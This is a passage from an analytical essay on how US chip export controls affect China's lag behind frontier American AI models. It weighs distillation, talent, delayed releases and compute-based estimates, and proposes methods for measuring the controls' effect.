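Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals, which would probably lengthen the lag even without export controls. But Interconnects describes them as having more funding than they can spend on compute, because the supply of chips is limited. Both may be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. A large investment in a company like Moonshot would be a useful test of whether money or chip supply was the constraint, since the company would either soon have much more compute or just pay more for the same scarce chips.

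An AI company with fewer paying customers earns less revenue and learns less about how people use its models. Xiaomi offered developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and Anthropic suspects it did this to collect their coding sessions and run them through Claude. If so, Xiaomi was short of realistic training data, though the case doesn't show how much the shortage slowed it.

The evidence on talent is mixed. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. It thinks this helps explain why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Interconnects considers China's and America's access to talent very similar. Neither source estimates how many months talent adds to the lag. A shortage of good researchers should show up even in work that needs little compute,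 and DeepSeek's widely admired methods suggest that the best Chinese teams have no such shortage.

American developers also buy more expert data. They pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have specialists solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren describes this as distilling from humans, while Chinese companies distill from the resulting American models. Losing access to those models would probably make data more expensive for Chinese developers and slow them for a while, but it need not hold them back permanently, because China has plenty of experts who could do the same work.

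American companies' use of AI in their own research could lengthen the lag more over time. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected them to grow. American companies have developed much stronger models since then. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers, so this cause depends partly on compute. Chinese developers can also use American models for research, as Alibaba did with Claude, but not the ones that companies keep for internal use.

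### When American companies hold models back

Delaying an American release can shorten China's measured lag. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the rules for releasing models with dangerous hacking or weapons-related abilities were unclear. scaling01 argued that nobody would have said Kimi K3 had caught up if the two companies had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1.

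How much an earlier American release would change the lag depends on which American models the follower scores near. Kimi K3's lag of about five months on the ECI was measured against models released in February and March, so releasing a stronger model earlier wouldn't have changed it. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first American model above Kimi K3 was Fable 5. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, and it had scored above Kimi K3, the lag to the first higher-scoring model would have been 3.3 months instead of 1.2.

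Delayed American releases can make the lag look shorter, then longer when the models come out as a group. This could account for part of the impression that China caught up in July and fell behind again in the autumn. The labs' internal dates would show whether it does, but few are public.

Holding a model back from public release may also slow Chinese AI development later. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. So the same decision can shorten the measured lag now but lengthen it for the next generation of Chinese models.

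### Why the causes can't simply be subtracted

Distillation and efficiency are partly responses to the chip controls. Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found more efficient methods because they had less compute. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since an American company's chips generate the data, and getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But American companies and universities also distill from models they don't own, so Chinese companies would probably do some distillation even without the controls.

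Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, because the developer still has to train on the data. On this view, export controls both encourage and limit distillation, and distillation has made the controls look less effective than they are.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose again that effective compute grows ninefold a year, and that Chinese developers would have a quarter of their rivals' compute without the controls but have only a tenth with them. Without the controls they would distill a little, saving a factor of 1.5. With the controls they distill more and save a factor of 3. The lags would be:

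| | A little distillation | More distillation |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the compute | 5.4 months | 1.6 months |
| A tenth of the compute | 10.4 months | 6.6 months |

The controls raise the lag by only 1.2 months, from 5.4 to 6.6, because the extra distillation makes up for most of the lost compute. If American companies could stop that extra distillation, the same controls would add five months. An analyst who sees only the 6.6 months can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the extra distillation. The analyst also can't just add back all the months saved by distillation, because Chinese companies would still do some distillation if they had more chips.

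The table lists what would help to distinguish each cause from the chip controls.

| Cause | Effect on the measured lag | What would distinguish it from the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Shortens it | The lag grows after safeguards improve, while Chinese compute stays the same |
| Following a known path | Shortens it, but can't put China ahead | Followers with free access to chips take about as long to catch up |
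| Published research and open weights | Shorten it if China benefits more than the US | Smaller Chinese developers slow down when DeepSeek stops publishing, with no change in their chips |
| More efficient training | Shortens it | Outsiders get the same savings from published methods without American outputs |
| Less capital and fewer customers | Lengthen it | New funding quickly brings more compute, with no change in the rules |
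| Talent | Lengthens it if China has fewer top researchers | Chinese teams are also behind in research that needs little compute |
| Less expert data | Lengthens it | The lag shrinks when Chinese companies buy more expert work, with no change in their chips |
| AI-assisted research in the US | Lengthens it | American progress speeds up while the ratio of compute between the countries stays the same |
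| Delayed American releases | Shorten it at first, then lengthen it when the models come out | The lag between public releases changes, but the lag between internal models doesn't |

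## Estimating the lag without export controls

The controls' effect on China's lag is the difference between two lags:

effect = observed lag − counterfactual lag.

Nobody can directly measure the counterfactual lag, the one China would have had without the controls. Suppose the observed lag is five months. If China would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls added three months. If it would have been five months behind anyway, they added nothing. If it would have been eight months behind, because its developers would have had less reason to save compute, the controls shortened the lag by three months. The observed lag alone therefore can't show whether the controls lengthened or shortened the lag, or by how much.

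### Which world to compare with

China's lag without export controls could differ a good deal depending on which controls are assumed to be absent. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the Netherlands never blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. SMIC would have received its first one in 2019 and probably bought many more. It might then have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, while Western chipmakers invested less. A narrower counterfactual keeps the machines out of China but removes the chip rule of October 2022, so Chinese developers buy Nvidia's best products.

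AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed Chinese models. It based the first conclusion on what SMIC would have done without the controls. For the second, it relied mainly on benchmarks that showed the two countries' models close together. Those benchmarks measure the current gap, but they don't show how large it would have been without the controls.

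American AI could also have developed differently without export controls. Nvidia can sell American developers the chips that China can't buy, which may have sped up progress at the frontier. But Nvidia has also lost revenue that it might have spent on developing better chips.

There is some evidence that export controls can stimulate innovation in the country they target. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on sales to China of goods with military uses. Officials had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods from the dropped categories, before and after the rule. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups equally.

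Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, but the affected companies raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications in the restricted technologies as before. However, officials chose which products to drop by considering military use, the volume of American exports and whether other countries sold the same goods, and any of these could also affect how companies respond. A company that patents substitutes for parts it used to import may still be worse off than before.

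Chinese companies, by contrast, filed fewer and weaker patents after the United States added them to the Entity List. Neither result measures months of AI progress, but together they are a good reason not to assume that export controls lengthen the lag, or that they shorten it.

### The missing baseline

The simplest design would compare the lag before and after October 2022. Epoch AI's series for China begins in 2023, so it doesn't cover the earlier period. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 to study how fast the frontier was advancing, but it advised caution with any score from before 2023.

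Chinese developers already had large language models before the export controls. Huawei presented PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, in April 2021, 11 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3, a Tsinghua University team released GLM-130B and reported that it beat GPT-3 on several English benchmarks. The lag before the controls was therefore 11 months measured by model size, and up to 26 months measured by the developers' own test results. Epoch AI's longest lag, 14 months in 2024, is within that range, so the lag could have shortened or lengthened since the controls began.

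An analyst could instead treat the tighter chip rule of November 2023 as the real start of the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) supports this choice by pointing to gaps in the first rule. But the data for 2023 are hardly better. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the best Chinese model from before the tighter rule is Yi-34B, which 01.AI released on November 2, 2023, with 117.0 points. GPT-4, the earliest American record holder in the data, has 126.2 points and came out 7.7 months earlier. Yi-34B was therefore at least 7.7 months behind, and possibly much more, because some American model probably passed 117 points before GPT-4 did.

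Compute data have a similar gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing power. It added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, and more again for 2024. Comparing these counts before and after the controls could therefore suggest that the controls increased Chinese compute, when owners may have disclosed less in the earlier years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and companies in both countries began to invest far more in language models. Even with a perfect baseline, a before-and-after comparison would count the effects of that investment as effects of the controls.

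### Followers that could buy the chips

Comparing China with developers that could buy any chip they could afford avoids some of these problems. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and measures each lag from the first American record holder that scored at least as high. Meta and xAI are American companies that were not at the frontier in mid-2026.

| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Months behind |
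|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 28 | 142.5 | 16.3 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 | 6.9 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.5 | July 8 | 153.9 | 6.9 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | 154.3 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 4.4 |

Mistral was more than three times as far behind the frontier as Moonshot in the same month. The American company xAI belongs to SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet xAI's Grok 4.5 was as far behind the frontier as GLM-5.2, and further behind than Kimi K3.

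A developer can therefore be about seven months behind without any export controls, so a lag of that length alone is not a sign that the controls work. But the comparison doesn't rule out that Moonshot might have been ahead with more chips. xAI and Meta may also have fallen behind for reasons of their own, such as poor management or a focus on other products.

No other country is a close match for China, which has a huge home market, many competing developers and a government that has made AI a priority. Mistral is almost the only European developer near the top of the index, and Epoch AI's scores include no South Korean models. The controls also affect the comparison countries. French developers can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China, and can build on Chinese open weights.

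Difference-in-differences can give a badly wrong estimate when France is the comparison. In July 2024, Mistral Large 2 was 3.5 months behind the United States. It scored 127.5, slightly above the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which had been 14.8 months behind at its release in June. (Epoch AI's own maximum of 14 months comes from older scores and a slightly different rule.) By April 2026, Mistral's lag had grown by 12.8 months and China's had shrunk by 9.8. The United States tightened the controls twice during that period, so the estimate would be that tighter controls shortened China's lag by more than 22 months.

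That result is absurd because the method assumes that, without the controls, both countries' lags would have changed by the same amount. But China's lag was shrinking and France's was growing for reasons mostly unrelated to the controls.

A more refined method, synthetic control, builds an artificial China from a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights to match China's past. It can't work here because a weighted average can't exceed its highest member, and for most of the period China scored above every available country except the United States.

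### From lost compute to lost months

Another approach needs no comparison group. It starts from the compute that the controls took away. Suppose they divide a developer's training compute by k, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds s points to a model's score. The model then loses s × log₁₀(k) points. If the frontier gains g points a year, the loss in months is

12 × s × log₁₀(k) / g.

With k = 4, s = 5 and g = 14, the model loses 3.0 points, or 2.6 months. The value of g is Epoch AI's estimate for the ECI since September 2024, but k and s are assumptions.

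Ho and colleagues published figures that can be used to calculate s. They looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in compute but share a training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on their original scale, so a tenfold increase added 0.387. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The same two models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and s is about 9. Calculated separately for each generation, s ranges from 7 to 11.

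The table shows the loss in months for several combinations, with g at 14.

| Points per tenfold compute (s) | Compute halved (k = 2) | Divided by 4 | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 11 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

The loss depends on the frontier's pace as much as on s. If s is 9 and compute is divided by four, the loss is 3.3 months when the frontier gains 20 points a year, as it did for a time around the start of 2026. The loss is 8.1 months if the frontier gains 8 points a year, its pace before April 2024.

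A study of a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, gives similar results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released from late 2022 to March 2025, excluding reasoning models. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a correct answer, after adjusting for the developer and the release period. Among the larger models of major developers, it added only 0.47.

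The best score in their data rose by 2.5 log-odds between Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 1.5 a year. At that pace, dividing compute by four causes a delay of 3.7 months with the higher figure and 2.2 with the lower one. The true delay is probably somewhat longer, because GPT-4 was already better than Llama 2 in July 2023, so the actual frontier rose more slowly than the best score in the data.

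### Why the calculation could be wrong

The hardest input to estimate is k, the ratio of the compute a Chinese developer would have used without the controls to the compute it did use. This differs from the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If the United States has seven times China's compute, but Chinese companies could only have afforded half as much as their American rivals, the controls account for a factor of 3.5 and smaller budgets account for the other factor of two. Some of China's chips may also be unused. AI Frontiers cited media reports in 2025 that up to 80% of them stood idle, partly because state-owned companies had managed their data centers badly.

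The value of s is also doubtful, because the Llama models predate the reasoning models that now lead the index. Two newer models allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴, a ratio of about 120. With s at 9, Grok 4 should have scored about 19 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, and better methods and other general progress might have made up nearly five of those points. That would leave a gap of about 14 points, or almost six with s at 5, but the actual difference was 0.8 points.

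This is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Some developers also use compute more effectively than others. Mertens and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same developer. After they adjusted for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Moonshot may also have benefited from distillation, which the formula leaves out.

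The formula is probably least reliable for followers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, which supports the containment camp's premise. But they also found that the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period. Chinese developers mostly aim at levels that others have already reached, so a shortage of compute may slow them less than the table suggests.

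A developer short of compute may also learn to use it better. If the controls make Chinese training e times as efficient as it would otherwise have been (e is a variable here, not the constant 2.718), the loss becomes s × log₁₀(k/e) points. With k = 4 and s = 9, the loss falls from 4.6 months to 3.3 if e is 1.5, and to zero if e is 4. If e is 6, the controls shorten the lag by 1.4 months.

There is little evidence of gains that large. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as effectively as small developers, the lowest figure among the ten major developers they studied. The estimate is too imprecise to rank DeepSeek with confidence and leaves out R1, but it suggests that DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency is not enough to show that the controls backfired.

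Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the United States. If the controls delayed Moonshot by 7.7 months, the high end of the calculation, then without them it would have been more than three months ahead. Anthropic thinks China could have surpassed American AI, so this is possible. But so large an effect would also imply that Chinese developers have considerable other strengths.

I think two to five months is a reasonable range if the controls cut a developer's training compute by a factor of four.

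### Rule changes as events

In an event study, the analyst looks for a change in the lag after each change in the rules, and should predict in advance which way the lag will move, by how much and when. The table gives these predictions, calculated from the formula with values of s from 5 to 9. The calculation assumes that every developer's training compute changes in proportion to the national total, which was equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025.

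| Event | Assumed change in compute | Expected change in the lag | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | About 10% less than otherwise | 0.2–0.3 months longer | From late 2025 |
| H20 licenses, summer 2025 | Almost none, since Beijing restricted imports | None | – |
| H200 approval, January 2026 | None by mid-May | None for models released by summer 2026 | – |
| Possible delivery of three million H200s | 2.5 times as much | 1.7–3.1 months shorter | 6–12 months after delivery |
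| Foreign data center rule, November 2026 | 23% less | 0.5–0.9 months longer | From about July 2027 |

The first prediction is that the H20 ban should lengthen the lag by little more than a week. China had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the ban. If it would have bought as many again by the end of 2025, the ban deprived it of roughly a tenth of its total AI computing power. China's standstill in late 2025 lengthened the lag by about four months, so losing the H20 is unlikely to be the main cause, unless a few leading developers had depended on it heavily.

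The H200 approval is a check on the method because it changed the rules without changing the supply of chips. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Brookings reports that none had received a chip by mid-May because Beijing objected. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports. China's lag still fell by half between V4 Pro in April and Kimi K3 in July. An analyst who knew only the date of the rule might have concluded that relaxing the controls helped China catch up.

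Most of the predicted effects are also too small to detect. Kimi K3's margin of error alone equals about two months in each direction, and a single model release often moves the lag by several months. Probably only a very large delivery of H200s would show up in the national figures.

Economists have had more success with trade, where monthly data are plentiful. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares exports of restricted and unrestricted products to China and other destinations from January 2017 to August 2024. It estimates that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year, but the increase became clear only after about eight months. Equipment exports from the European Union more than doubled.

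The 21% is not an estimate of k, because customs categories mix AI chips with ordinary ones and Nvidia's chips often travel from Taiwan without passing through the United States. But the study shows that buyers find other suppliers, and that research covering only the first few months after a rule could miss much of the response.

In the study closest to AI itself, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often people copied, or "forked", software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events: three export controls and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. For projects related to language models, forks linked to China rose by 0.143 per project per week, and those linked to the United States rose by 0.012. The study also used unrelated software projects as a comparison.

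They inferred each developer's country from the time of day and counted 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, so their Chinese group must include many developers elsewhere. Another problem is that DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, within five weeks of that month's export rule, so people may have copied Chinese software because of V3 rather than the rule.

Jin and colleagues also found that, after October 2022, China published more papers on saving compute relative to the United States. This fits the idea that a shortage encourages efficiency. But they measured the difference in the number of papers, which also grows if Chinese researchers publish more AI papers of all kinds. Neither result shows whether Chinese models became better or worse.

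### Comparing Chinese developers with each other

Developers that rent chips abroad and those that use chips at home share a government, a language and domestic chip suppliers, so the November 2026 rule allows a closer comparison than any between countries. An analyst would compare how much each group's scores change relative to the frontier. If the renters lose half their compute and the others lose none, the formula predicts that the renters will fall 1.5 to 2.7 points (1.3 to 2.3 months) further behind.

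ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would be an obvious company to include. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, describes a project in Malaysia that would give ByteDance about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion. Those chips would provide roughly as much compute, by rated speed, as Huawei's whole Horinger site. But Epoch AI's September scores include no ByteDance model, so someone would have to test its models before and after the rule takes full effect.

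DeepSeek plans to rely on a large Huawei cluster in China, so it could belong to the other group. The analyst would have to assign companies to groups before seeing any results. The analyst would also need to know how much compute each company rents, which companies rarely publish.

Even then, the groups might not stay separate. Renters that lose foreign compute will try to get more chips in China, which leaves fewer for everyone else. Both groups would then slow down, and the comparison would understate the effect of the rule. Published weights and methods also make the comparison understate the effect, since a company that falls behind can copy one that hasn't. The groups may also differ in how much money they have, because renting tens of thousands of chips abroad is expensive.

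Six companies is also a small sample. With three renters and three others, there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six are the renters. Even if all three renters do worse than all three others, there is a one-in-20 chance of that happening by luck. Several releases from each company would make its average more reliable, but there would still be only six companies to compare.

Studies of sanctioned companies have more data to draw on. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses a large international database to compare the finances of companies under controls with those of other companies. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) examines research at Chinese companies on the Entity List. Such methods work less well for AI models because only a handful of Chinese companies compete near the frontier and the chip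 rules apply to all of them.

### Evidence that should change minds

If several developers lose half their compute in 2027 but keep pace with both the frontier and Chinese rivals that lost none for the next two generations of models, even supporters of the controls should doubt that the controls slow training. The claim that the controls limit how many customers Chinese developers can serve needs separate evidence, such as waiting times and the number of tokens those developers process.

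A critic should reconsider if the renters fall behind by about the predicted amount, the others don't, and both groups have lost similar amounts of access to American models' outputs. Deliveries of H200s would provide a test in the opposite direction. If the companies that received them gained two or three points on those that didn't, it would be hard to argue that chips don't affect the quality of Chinese models.

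Internal records from a developer like Moonshot or DeepSeek would be stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Purchase plans from before a rule would show how many chips the company wanted and could pay for, which is the missing part of k. Training schedules would show which runs it postponed and why. Supporters of the controls should lower their estimate of the effect if the company ran out of money before it ran out of chips to buy. If it had the money but couldn't get the chips, and shelved experiments that later worked for an American rival, critics should raise their estimate.
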